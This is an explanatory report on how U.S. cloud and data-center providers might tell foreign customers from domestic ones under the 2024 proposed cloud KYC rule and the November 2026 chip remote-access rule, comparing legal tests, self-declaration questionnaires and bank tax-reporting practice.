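# Determining whether a cloud customer is foreign without verifying everyone

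## What a foreign-only duty asks of a cloud provider

Cloud providers rent out computing on which customers run their own software. Since 2021, the U.S. government has been working on rules that would require these companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers but not their domestic ones. Such a rule imposes a foreign-only duty. The alternative is a universal check, which verifies the identity of every customer. Identity verification, known in banking as know-your-customer (KYC), means checking what customers say about themselves against documents or independent records.

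A foreign-only duty requires a cloud provider to work out which customers are foreign, which it would not need to do if it checked everyone. For customers in the United States, the duty may well be lighter than a universal check.

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, published a detailed version of such a duty on January 29, 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The text is a proposed rule, so it shows what the department wanted providers to do but does not bind them.

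### What the customer rents

U.S. rules call this kind of renting infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the proposal's definition in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The definition covers any product that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and lets the customer run software it chooses, including operating systems. The customer does not usually control the physical machines, but it does control nearly everything that happens on them.

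IaaS customers choose which programs to run, unlike customers of a service such as web-based email, where the vendor has already chosen the program. The same rented server can hold a shop's website or stolen files, and a large enough group of servers can train an AI model.

The definition is broad enough to cover part of a machine that several customers share (a "virtual private server"), a whole machine for one customer ("bare metal"), and free trials. It also covers resellers, who rent computing in order to rent it out again. A provider that sells to a reseller has a contract with the reseller and may not know who is using the machines.

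### How an account is opened

In 2021, the department asked what cloud providers collect before they open an account. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarized the responses, reporting that practice varies but that providers normally require an email address and a payment method. These details offer little help in determining whether a customer is foreign. An email address shows only that somebody can read mail sent there. A payment method is better evidence, at least when a bank backs it.

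The provider learns about the customer in stages. At sign-up the customer fills in a form, and everything on it is self-reported. At payment the provider receives a card number, a bank account or perhaps a cryptocurrency wallet, which may or may not lead back to a company that knows its holder. When the customer first connects to the rented machine, the provider sees an IP address, the number that marks where traffic enters the internet. Each later visit adds an address and a time of day. After six months the account may look quite different, because the customer has moved, hired staff abroad or passed the login to someone else.

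The proposal's list of required information follows roughly the same path. From each foreign customer a provider would have to obtain:

- a name, a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or wallet address;
- the IP addresses from which the customer reaches or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

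A company would also have to state the jurisdiction under whose laws it exists and name its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who substantially control it or own at least 25 percent of it.

The draft requires the provider to have all of this before it opens the account. That cannot be meant literally for the last item, the IP records, because customers can't log in until the account exists, and the draft ties those records to "ongoing verification." But the provider still has to decide whether a customer is foreign at the start, when it has the least evidence. Better evidence comes later, when the customer already has access to the machines.

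### Why governments want to know who rents

The original worry was hacking. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, foreign actors have used rented U.S. servers to steal intellectual property and sensitive data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure. Because rentals are temporary, these actors can quickly move to another U.S. provider's servers once an operation ends or an investigator notices it. Foreign resellers make them harder to trace, because even with a court order, an investigator can't get useful records from a reseller that never tracked who its customers were.

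Large AI models raised a second worry. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, and a foreign group that cannot buy the hardware might rent it. In 2024 the department was concerned about models that could assist or automate malicious cyber activity.

These worries lead to different uses for a customer's name. Investigators want records they can search after an attack. The proposal would also let the Secretary of Commerce impose "special measures" that bar or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or for foreign persons in particular countries. A provider cannot apply a ban on a country's customers without some idea of where its own customers are. For AI, the department wanted a report whenever a foreign person did business with a provider to train a model of the kind it was worried about.

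Limiting the duty to foreign customers fits the legal powers behind the proposal. The proposal rests on executive orders that draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute for threats from abroad. The president used the Act in 2015 to declare a national emergency over malicious cyber activity by people wholly or largely outside the United States, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The Act is therefore an awkward basis for demanding identity documents from domestic customers.

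### Classifying a customer and verifying a customer

A duty to verify foreign customers gives a cloud provider two tasks. The provider must classify customers, which means deciding whether each one is foreign or domestic, and then verify the foreign ones, which means establishing who they are.

Classifying a customer as foreign and verifying their identity are separate tasks. Suppose someone signs up as Marie Dubois of Lyon, with a French bank card and a French internet connection. The provider can classify her as foreign with some confidence without verifying anything, though the name may be made up. If another customer sends in a genuine Indian passport and a matching photograph, the provider knows who the customer is but not whether they are foreign under the proposal, which counts permanent residents and anyone located in the United States as U.S. persons, whatever passport they carry.

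The proposal deals with the tasks in separate paragraphs. Each provider would write a customer identification program, a set of procedures for collecting and verifying identities. The AGORA text defines this program as covering how the provider collects identifying information about "its customers" and how it verifies the identity of "its foreign customers." The difference in wording is probably deliberate, and it matters because providers would collect some information about every customer but verify the identity of only the foreign ones.

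The provider first has to determine whether the prospective customer and all of its beneficial owners are U.S. persons. If they all are, the rest of the rule does not apply to that account. If even one owner is foreign, it does. For example, a Delaware company would not be exempt if 30 percent of it were owned by a man living in Berlin who was neither a U.S. citizen nor a U.S. permanent resident.

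The provider must then verify the identity of any foreign customer or owner. It may use documents, other means, or both, but if it uses documents it must have a way to check that they are valid. It needs a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, which is well short of certainty. If it cannot reach that belief, its procedures must specify when it will refuse the account, when it will allow restricted use in the meantime, and when it will close an existing account. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account is closed or last used.

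Mistaking a foreign customer for a U.S. one is more serious than the reverse. A U.S. customer classified as foreign is annoyed and has to produce some papers, but a foreign customer classified as U.S. skips verification altogether, and nothing later in the process is likely to catch the error. The people with the strongest reason to pose as U.S. customers are the ones the department most wants to find, since honest foreign customers gain very little by doing so.

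The provider owes its duty only for foreign customers, but it must examine every customer at least enough to tell which ones are foreign. The proposal would accordingly require reasonable due diligence on anyone who claims to be a U.S. person. The burden on American customers depends on how closely the provider has to look. Reading the issuing country off a payment card that the customer was going to use anyway requires nothing extra from an American customer. Requiring a passport from everyone to find out who is foreign would turn the foreign-only duty into a universal check.

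### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The duty goes back to Executive Order 13984 of January 19, 2021, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring U.S. providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or maintain accounts. On September 24, 2021, the Commerce Department asked the public how it should carry out the order, and it received 21 comments.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, commenters generally supported having providers verify *all* prospective customers, which went further than the order did. Some doubted that identity checks would work, because capable attackers would get around them. Others wanted each provider to be free to match its checks to its own risks, and most expected a burden that the department should weigh against the security gained. The department took up the request for flexibility. It also proposed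 that a provider could apply for an exemption from the identification requirements if it showed that it had a sound security program for deterring abuse. An exempt provider would not have to sort its customers under those requirements.

Executive Order 14110, issued October 30, 2023, extended the project from hacking to AI. It called for reports on foreign customers who train large models, and it directed the department to require U.S. providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verify customers too. The January 2024 proposal combined the requirements of the two orders, with comments due by April 29.

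On January 20, 2025, Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that called for the reports on AI training. The customer identification program still has a presidential order behind it, the older Executive Order 13984. When the president continued the underlying national emergency on March 24, 2026, the Federal Register notice listed that order among the steps taken to address the emergency and recorded a revocation only for the 2023 order.

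It is unclear whether the Commerce Department intends to finish the rule, and the 2024 proposal binds nobody unless it does. AGORA listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in March 2025, and there has been no sign since of a final version or a formal withdrawal. Twice a year, the federal government publishes the Unified Agenda, a list of the rules its agencies are working on. In *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reviewed the department's latest entries and did not include the cloud proposal among the pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. The omission is weak evidence of the department's plans, because the firm covered only rules that affect international trade.

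Congress has been approaching the matter through export law. The Remote Access Security Act would bar foreign entities from using export-controlled technology over a network without a Commerce Department license, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). A provider would therefore again need to know whether the remote user was foreign. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it with the Senate Banking Committee in August.

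A related rule has been in force since November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will serve a data center that provides significant computing to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China.

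## Choosing the legal test of who is foreign

The cloud proposal of January 2024 and the chip rule of November 2026 both single out foreign customers but define them differently. The proposal uses a U.S.-person test, under which everyone who is not a U.S. person is foreign. The chip rule uses a headquarters test, which covers companies based in, or ultimately owned from, China and a few other places. A software firm in Lyon with French owners is foreign under the proposal but not under the chip rule.

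The legal test determines what a provider has to find out. A U.S. passport is enough to show that its holder is a U.S. person, but it is almost no help in establishing where a company has its headquarters. To apply the headquarters test, the provider needs the company's ownership chart, which is irrelevant when the customer is a student renting one server.

### The U.S.-person test

The proposal's definition, as AGORA reproduces it, gives four ways to be a U.S. person:

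- being a U.S. citizen;
- being a lawful permanent resident of the United States;
- being an entity organized under U.S. law, federal or state, which includes the entity's foreign branches;
- being located in the United States.

Any one of these four conditions is enough. The proposal defines a foreign person as a person who meets none of them.

Citizenship and permanent residence don't depend on where a person is living. A U.S. citizen who has lived in Berlin for thirty years is still a U.S. person, and so is a green-card holder on a long posting to Toronto, as long as the status lasts. Ordinary account data doesn't show either status. The customer in Berlin probably has a German payment card, address and internet connection.

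Whether a company is foreign depends on its place of organization, meaning the jurisdiction whose law created it, which is usually easy to look up. A foreign branch is part of the same legal entity as the rest of the company, so the Paris branch of a New York company is a U.S. person. A subsidiary is a separate company, so one that the New York company sets up under French law is foreign. The branch and the subsidiary might share an office, but the proposal defines the customer as whoever contracts for the account, so the provider has to check which of them signed the contract.

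Presence is the broadest condition. It covers "any person located in the United States," with no minimum stay or immigration status requirement, so as written it includes tourists. "Person" includes entities as well as individuals, and the draft doesn't define "located," so a French company with an office in New York could argue that it is located in the United States too.

Presence is also the only one of the four that a customer can gain or lose by traveling. A student who opens an account in Ohio is a U.S. person in May, a foreign customer during a summer in Chengdu, and a U.S. person again in September, though only the account's IP addresses may have changed.

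Because meeting any one condition makes a customer American, it is much easier to prove that a customer is American than that they are foreign. Proof that someone is in Ohio is enough, but if they are in Berlin, the provider still has to rule out US citizenship and permanent residence. In practice, a provider would more likely treat customers as foreign until they show otherwise.

The same definition determines which providers the proposal covers. A U.S. provider is any U.S. person that offers IaaS, so the overseas branch of an American cloud company would have to run the test on its customers.

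### Owners must pass the test too

The proposal exempts a company that is a U.S. person only if all its beneficial owners are also U.S. persons. A beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. Many companies have no 25 percent owner. If five founders hold equal shares, for example, each has 20 percent and none meets the ownership part of the definition. The control part has no percentage threshold, so it can cover someone who holds no shares. A chief executive is an obvious candidate, though the draft does not define "substantial control."

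Beneficial owners are always individuals, so if another company owns the customer, the provider has to trace ownership up to people and apply the U.S.-person test to each of them. The result depends partly on where they live. A Chinese founder living in Ohio does not disqualify her Delaware company from the exemption, because she is located in the United States. If she moves to Shanghai and is neither a U.S. citizen nor a permanent resident, the company loses the exemption.

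The provider may not hear about the move. The draft would have providers require customers to report new beneficial owners, but this founder was already one. The draft also calls for periodic checks that the provider's information is still accurate, and these might eventually catch the change.

### The headquarters test

U.S. export controls have applied the headquarters test to physical shipments of advanced chips since November 17, 2023, before the November 2026 rule. An exporter needs a license for these shipments if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a U.S. arms embargo, which the export rules label D:5.

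In 2025 exporters had reason to doubt that this still held. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued that January, had moved the requirement for the most advanced chips into a new part of the regulations. In May the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied, even to companies located outside the D:5 countries and Macau. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company counted as Chinese for this purpose. The guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

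That left remote use largely uncovered by the export rules. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on one in Malaysia, because renting did not move the chip and so did not count as an export. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014.

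The November 2026 rule still does not treat renting out computing as an export, but it controls the chips inside the data center and makes their export depend on who will be renting them.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new control is in section 744.24 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the license requirement to exports of advanced chips, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The requirement applies when there is "knowledge", which in export law covers more than certainty, that the data center will supply significant computing to a company that meets the headquarters test. Officials decide license applications case by case.

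The license therefore concerns the hardware, and the renter does not apply for it. A server maker shipping to a data center in Johor has to consider who the data center's customers will be, although it has no contract with them. The duty can also arise later, if a data center buys its chips for local customers and then begins renting large amounts of computing to a Chinese company. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must then get a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the party with the chips had no part in the original sale.

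**The threshold.** A volume of computing is significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in U.S. export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

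Nvidia's specifications put its H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, leaving aside a shortcut for data that contains many zeros. That gives:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion such operations per second, or 36,000 TPP, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. With eight chips per server, the threshold is roughly 95 servers of H100s or 42 of B200s. A student or a small web business will never use close to that many, but a company training a large model easily could.

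It is less clear how to add up the total. Morrison Foerster reports that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers," meaning sites networked so that they share work and data as one. Splitting a large customer between two linked buildings would therefore not avoid the threshold. Suppose, though, that ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building. Each uses about 1.6 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they use 15.8 million. The bureau's explanation of the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies," so it is unclear which figure counts. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as matters for industry comment. A cautious operator would add the customers together, which means applying the headquarters test to small customers as well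 as large ones.

TPP also measures speed, not work done, so using 800 H100s for an hour gives the same TPP as using them for a year.

**Existing services.** Data centers that were already supplying significant computing to these companies when the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. As the rule is worded, applying by that date is not enough. Those that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions," a vague threat but a serious one for a business that needs a steady supply of new chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

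The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each visitor. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception depends on what the customer does with the machines rather than who the customer is. A provider that rents out bare servers may have little evidence of that use beyond what the customer says.

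**Ownership.** Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip foundries must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns part of a customer or controls it, even through other companies. This covers some ownership that would not trigger the license requirement. Suppose two Dutch founders own 70 percent of an Amsterdam company and a Shenzhen company owns the other 30 percent. The license requirement would probably not apply, because the Amsterdam company is headquartered in the Netherlands and the Shenzhen company is probably not its parent. A data center with the Amsterdam company as a customer would still have to find out about the Shenzhen company's stake.

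The rule also requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a U.S. headquarters or a U.S. ultimate parent are exempt. This reverses the headquarters test, since the exporter has to establish that its buyer is American. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Other provisions tighten the checks on foundries that make advanced chips for designers in certain countries and formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule.

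All of this is in force, but it is an interim final rule and may change. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

### Data centers inside the United States

The rule refers to data centers "wherever located," but it almost certainly does not cover those in the United States. The license requirement applies to an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, and under the export regulations an in-country transfer takes place within a single *foreign* country. Moving a chip from an American warehouse to an American data center is none of these.

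The government's descriptions fit this reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The May guidance on the parallel requirement for chip shipments applied to "all destinations outside the United States." Two weeks after the rule took effect, Nanos and colleagues pointed out that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

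One uncertainty is how to count linked data centers. If an operator runs sites in Virginia and Malaysia as a single system, the computing in Virginia might count toward the total that triggers a license for the chips in Malaysia.

Oddly, a Shenzhen company that wants 1,000 H100s can create a licensing problem for a data center in Malaysia but not, under this rule, for one in Virginia. The U.S.-person test would apply in Virginia, but it is still a proposal, and it would require verification and record-keeping, not a license.

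### A private ownership test

Companies can also set their own tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced one in September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in certain regions, including China, and it extended the refusal to companies controlled by owners in those regions, wherever the companies operate. The exclusion covers any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in one of those regions.

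Anthropic sells access to its models rather than renting out servers, but its test is a useful comparison. Like the headquarters test, it doesn't depend only on where a customer is registered. But people can dispute which shareholder is the "ultimate parent," whereas a provider with the ownership figures can calculate whether a share exceeds 50 percent. That threshold is far less strict than the proposal's 25 percent, but crossing it means losing the service, while crossing the proposal's threshold means that a foreign owner has to be identified.

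### Six customers under the three tests

The table applies the tests to six customers. It assumes that none of the non-citizens is a U.S. permanent resident and that neither Delaware company has a parent company. "Covered" means the customer's computing counts toward the 12,000,000 TPP threshold when it comes from a data center outside the United States.

| Customer | U.S.-person test (2024 proposal) | Headquarters test (November 2026 rule) | Anthropic's ownership test | Deciding fact, and whether a provider could observe it |
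|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. citizen in Berlin | U.S. person | Not covered | Not excluded | Citizenship. A passport shows it; the card, address and IP address all point to Germany. |
| Chinese citizen studying in Ohio | U.S. person while in the country | Not covered | Not excluded | Presence in the United States. An IP address suggests it but does not prove it. |
| Delaware company whose sole owner is a foreigner in Singapore | Not exempt, because the owner is foreign | Not covered | Not excluded | The owner's status. The company has to disclose it. |
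| Delaware company with no 25 percent owner, run by a non-citizen in Toronto | Not exempt, because a foreign person controls it | Not covered | Not excluded | Who is in control. Logins from Toronto are a hint at most. |
| Irish subsidiary of a Shenzhen company | Foreign | Covered | Excluded if majority-owned | Irish registration for the U.S.-person test, which is easy to see; the Shenzhen parent for the other two, which takes ownership records. |
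| Texan who opens an account for someone abroad | U.S. person on paper | Covered only if the computing is really for a company that meets the test | Not excluded on the Texan's own details | Who will use the account. Nothing at sign-up shows it. |

The data on the two individuals at the top suggest the wrong status for each. A provider that relied on cards and addresses would classify the American in Berlin as foreign. The student in Ohio is a U.S. person but may have a Chinese passport and a Chinese bank card. The headquarters test does not obviously apply to either of them, since an individual acting alone has no headquarters.

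Both Delaware companies look American on a normal sign-up form. The one with an owner in Singapore is easier to identify as foreign, because one person owns all of it and a truthful answer to a single question would reveal him. The company run from Toronto is harder to identify. Its shareholders might all be American, and if the provider asked only about owners with at least 25 percent, the company would truthfully answer that it had none. The provider would also have to ask who runs the company.

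The Irish subsidiary shows most clearly how the test determines which signals matter. Under the proposal, this is the simplest case in the table because an Irish company with an Irish card and address is foreign, and the provider can move on to verifying it. Under the headquarters test, the same signals are misleading because they all point to Ireland, while the parent company's headquarters is in Shenzhen.

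The proposal's wording is unclear about the Texan's account. The customer is whoever contracts for the account, here the Texan, who is a U.S. person. But the exemption covers accounts opened "for use by that U.S. person," and this one is for somebody else. The proposal's statement of purpose also refers to accounts in which foreign persons "have an interest." So the account is probably not exempt. The definition of beneficial owner doesn't help much, because it concerns people who control a *customer*, and the person abroad may control the account without controlling the Texan.

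The November rule is clearer on this point because it covers direct and indirect access, and computing supplied "to or for" a company that meets the headquarters test. A Shenzhen company is therefore still covered if it gets its computing through a Texan. In either case, the provider's practical difficulty is that the Texan's name, card, address and passport are all genuine but don't belong to the person who will use the machines.

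## Asking customers to declare whether they are foreign

The easiest way to find out whether a customer is foreign is to ask. A self-declaration, meaning the customer's own statement of nationality, residence or ownership, adds a few fields to a form the customer is already filling in. For some facts, the provider has hardly any other source at sign-up. A truthful customer in Berlin can disclose U.S. citizenship that a German card and address don't reveal, and a truthful Delaware company can name the people who control it, whom no public register lists.

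### Why one box is not enough

The obvious form, a single box marked "I am a U.S. person," requires customers to apply a legal definition that most have never read. The Chinese student in Ohio would probably leave it blank, although the 2024 proposal counts anyone located in the United States as a U.S. person. The Delaware company with an owner in Singapore would honestly tick it, because the box covers only the company and not its owner.

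A ticked box also gives the provider little to check. Suppose a customer instead writes that she is a Canadian citizen, holds a green card and lives in Ohio. The provider can compare her address with her payment card and IP address, and it knows which answers could soon change. If a new legal test comes into force, it can reclassify her using the answers it already has.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggested that chip exporters ask their buyers factual questions. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) includes questions about the customer's line of business and website, the end user if different, and where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A named individual then signs and dates the answers.

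The list is voluntary and concerns hardware, but cloud providers are among the buyers who have to answer it. Under the same guidance, exporters should be suspicious of a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, which a provider can hardly do without asking them.

### A questionnaire for the 2024 definition

The following questions would cover the proposal's definition, with one addition for the headquarters test.

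Every customer:

1. What is the full legal name of the person or organization that will hold the account?
2. Are you opening the account for anyone else, or will anyone else use it? If so, who are they and where are they?
3. From which countries will people use or administer the account?

Individuals:

4. Of which countries are you a citizen?
5. Are you a lawful permanent resident of the United States?
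6. What is your street address, and which country are you in today?

Organizations:

7. Under the law of which country or U.S. state does the organization exist?
8. Which individuals own or control at least 25 percent of it, directly or through other companies?
9. Which other individuals have substantial control over it, such as a chief executive?
10. What are the answers to questions 4 to 6 for each individual named?
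11. Where are the headquarters of the organization and of its ultimate parent?

The provider can apply the proposal's test directly to the answers, putting customers who fail it or leave a relevant answer blank in the foreign group. The law firm Steptoe reads the proposal as requiring a provider to apply the whole identification program unless it can determine that the customer and all its owners are U.S. persons. The questions don't cover the French company's possible claim to be "located" in New York, so the provider may treat a U.S. customer as foreign, which is safer than the opposite mistake.

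The proposal would already require foreign customers to supply much of this information, so the extra burden falls on American customers. An American company would have to name its owners and give their citizenship, which it may never have told a supplier.

Question 9 is meant to identify cases like a Delaware company run from Toronto, and Question 2 is meant to identify cases like a Texan opening an account for someone abroad. Question 2 works only if the customer answers honestly, which someone paid to open an account for another person won't do.

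### What a declaration achieves

Most customers have no reason to lie about whether they are foreign, so a provider can sort them correctly with almost no effort by asking. It can reserve stronger (step-up) checks for customers who say they are foreign, don't answer, or give answers that conflict with other evidence.

A declaration also exposes customers who lie to some legal liability. Section 764.2(g) of the export regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), prohibits false statements and certifications to U.S. officials, made directly or "indirectly through any other person." The ban applies only in particular settings, such as an investigation or the preparation of an export control document. If a customer lies about its headquarters and a data center repeats the lie in a license application, the customer has probably broken this rule. The rule probably doesn't cover a false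 answer on an ordinary sign-up page that no official sees, but the provider can still close the account if its terms require true answers.

None of this worries someone in another country who is using an invented name. It matters more to a customer who uses a real name and has a bank account in Texas. The wording of the question makes a difference for that customer, who could plausibly claim to have misunderstood "U.S. person" but would find it much harder to claim the same about "Of which countries are you a citizen?"

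Finally, a declaration shifts blame from the provider to a customer who lies. The provider has a good defense if it had no reason to doubt the answer, though how good depends on what else it knew.

### When a provider may rely on the answer

The November 2026 rule applies when the party moving the chips has "knowledge" of who will use them. Section 772.1 of the export regulations defines that word broadly. The definition, as quoted on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, covers both positive knowledge that something is so and "an awareness of a high probability" that it is. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts, which lawyers call willful blindness. The high-probability standard has been in the export rules since 1996 and also appears in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the U.S. law against bribing foreign officials.

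A data center operator can therefore "know" that a customer has a Chinese parent company even if the customer has denied it in writing and nobody at the data center is certain.

Under *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter that sees no red flags may rely on what the customer has stated and has no general duty to "go behind" it. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that the goods may be headed for an improper use, user or destination. If one appears, the exporter must ask about it and then reconsider everything it has learned. If the explanation is satisfactory, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, for example in a license application.

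Many of the listed red flags are about freight and packaging, which tells a cloud provider nothing. Others in the standing guidance and the 2025 chip guidance carry over fairly easily:

- The customer is reluctant to explain the intended use, or won't say where its headquarters or ultimate parent is.
- The order doesn't fit the customer's business, or a customer with only a home address wants far more computing than an individual could use.
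- The telephone number belongs to a different country from the one the customer claims.
- The company has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- The customer shares an address with a company on a U.S. restricted-party list.

Suppose a company tells the operator of a data center in Johor that it is based in Singapore and has no Chinese parent. It wants 800 H100s, just over the threshold in the November rule. But its Chinese website gives a head office in Hangzhou. When the operator asks about this, the company produces records showing that it moved its management to Singapore two years ago and never updated the page. The operator could reasonably accept that. If an employee had noticed the page and the operator had filed the declaration without asking, an investigator could later say that the operator had disregarded the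 Hangzhou address.

Refusing to answer can be worse than giving an awkward answer. In *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024), BIS advises banks that a single financial red flag doesn't necessarily prove anything, but that some can be enough by themselves to establish "knowledge", including a customer's refusal to give details such as company ownership. BIS wrote this for banks, but exporters face the same definition of knowledge, so a data center that let large customers skip question 11 would be taking a considerable risk.

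A company also cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding bad information. BIS calls this self-blinding, and it usually counts against the company in an enforcement case. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's. If a support engineer regularly helps a customer's staff at their head office in Hangzhou, the company may "know" where the customer is based even if its compliance team does not.

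Leaving a question off a form is less clearly self-blinding, because the guidance concerns information a provider would have received in the normal course of business. A provider that deleted the headquarters question because it disliked the answers would be in a much weaker position than one that had never asked it.

The freedom to rely on customers does not override an "express requirement" in the export rules, and the November 2026 rule expressly requires robust due diligence on customers' ownership. A data center that only collects declarations about ownership probably does not meet that requirement. The 2024 proposal would not allow reliance on declarations alone either, because it would require reasonable diligence on anyone who claims to be a U.S. person. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024),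 the proposal uses a similar definition of knowledge, but for the separate duty to report foreign customers' AI training.

### How banks sort their customers

Banks have asked a similar question for years, for tax purposes. A customer of a U.S. bank typically signs one of two Internal Revenue Service (IRS) forms under penalty of perjury. U.S. persons use Form W-9 and give a taxpayer number. Foreign individuals use Form W-8BEN and give their citizenship, permanent address and, in many cases, a foreign tax number. A W-8BEN generally lapses at the end of the third calendar year after the customer signs it, so the bank has to ask again.

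The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA) pushes banks outside the United States to find and report their American customers. A bank that doesn't cooperate can lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adapted the method in its Common Reporting Standard of 2014. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the standard, though the United States has not. Their banks report customers who are tax residents of other participating jurisdictions.

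Someone opening a new account gives the bank a self-declaration, which tax rules call a "self-certification." The bank then applies a reasonableness test, comparing the certification with everything else it collected when the account was opened, including identity documents obtained under anti-money-laundering rules. For accounts opened before the rules began, the bank searches its records for "indicia," facts suggesting it may have to report the customer. The table lists these indicia alongside what a cloud provider is likely to have.

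| Indicium | FATCA | Common Reporting Standard | Cloud provider at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on file | U.S. citizen or resident | Resident of a reportable country | The declaration itself |
| Place of birth | United States | Not used | Nothing, unless it asks |
| Home or mailing address | In the United States | In a reportable country | An address the customer typed in |
| Telephone number | A U.S. number | A number in a reportable country and none in the bank's own | A number, perhaps confirmed by text message |
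| Standing instructions to transfer money | To a U.S. account | To an account in a reportable country, except from deposit accounts | No equivalent, though the payment method is a related clue |
| Power of attorney or signing authority | Held by someone with a U.S. address | Held by someone with an address in a reportable country | Administrators' details, usually added later |
| "In care of" or "hold mail" address | If it is the only address on file | If it is in a reportable country and is the only address on file | Usually nothing |

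Place of birth appears only under FATCA because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, while the OECD standard is based on residence.

How thoroughly banks must search depends on how much money is in the account. Under the model agreements through which most countries apply FATCA, banks may skip individuals' older accounts that held $50,000 or less on June 30, 2014. For accounts between $50,000 and $1 million, they search their electronic records. Above $1 million, they may also have to search paper files, and they ask the customer's relationship manager what he or she knows. New deposit accounts of up to $50,000 are exempt from self-certification. The OECD standard has no minimum for individuals, but it also requires a deeper search above $1 million. Both systems let banks skip companies' older accounts of up to $250,000.

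A customer can rebut an indicium of U.S. status. Someone born in Chicago, for example, can give the bank a self-certification of foreign status, a foreign passport, and either proof of having given up U.S. citizenship or a reasonable explanation for not having that proof or not being a citizen. If the customer doesn't clear up the contradiction, the bank treats the account as American and reports it. For a new account, the bank can't rely on a certification it has reason to think is wrong, so it has to get a valid one or treat the account as reportable. A cloud provider could copy this rule by treating any customer with an unresolved contradiction as foreign.

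It is hard to measure how often people lie on these forms, because a successful lie leaves the account unreported. *Escaping the Exchange of Information* (Langenmayr and Zyska, 2023) provides some indirect evidence from countries that sell citizenship to investors, who can use their new passports to support a misleading claim of residence. It found that deposits in tax havens rose after a country began selling citizenship, which suggests that some tax evaders were using the passports this way.

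The OECD had already responded to the problem in 2018 with more factual questions. It suggested that banks ask customers from countries with risky schemes whether they had residence rights elsewhere, whether they had spent more than 90 days in another country in the previous year, and where they had filed tax returns.

Honest customers also cause problems when they leave out information. The U.S. Government Accountability Office found in *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019) that the IRS struggled to match foreign banks' reports to tax returns because taxpayer numbers were missing or wrong.

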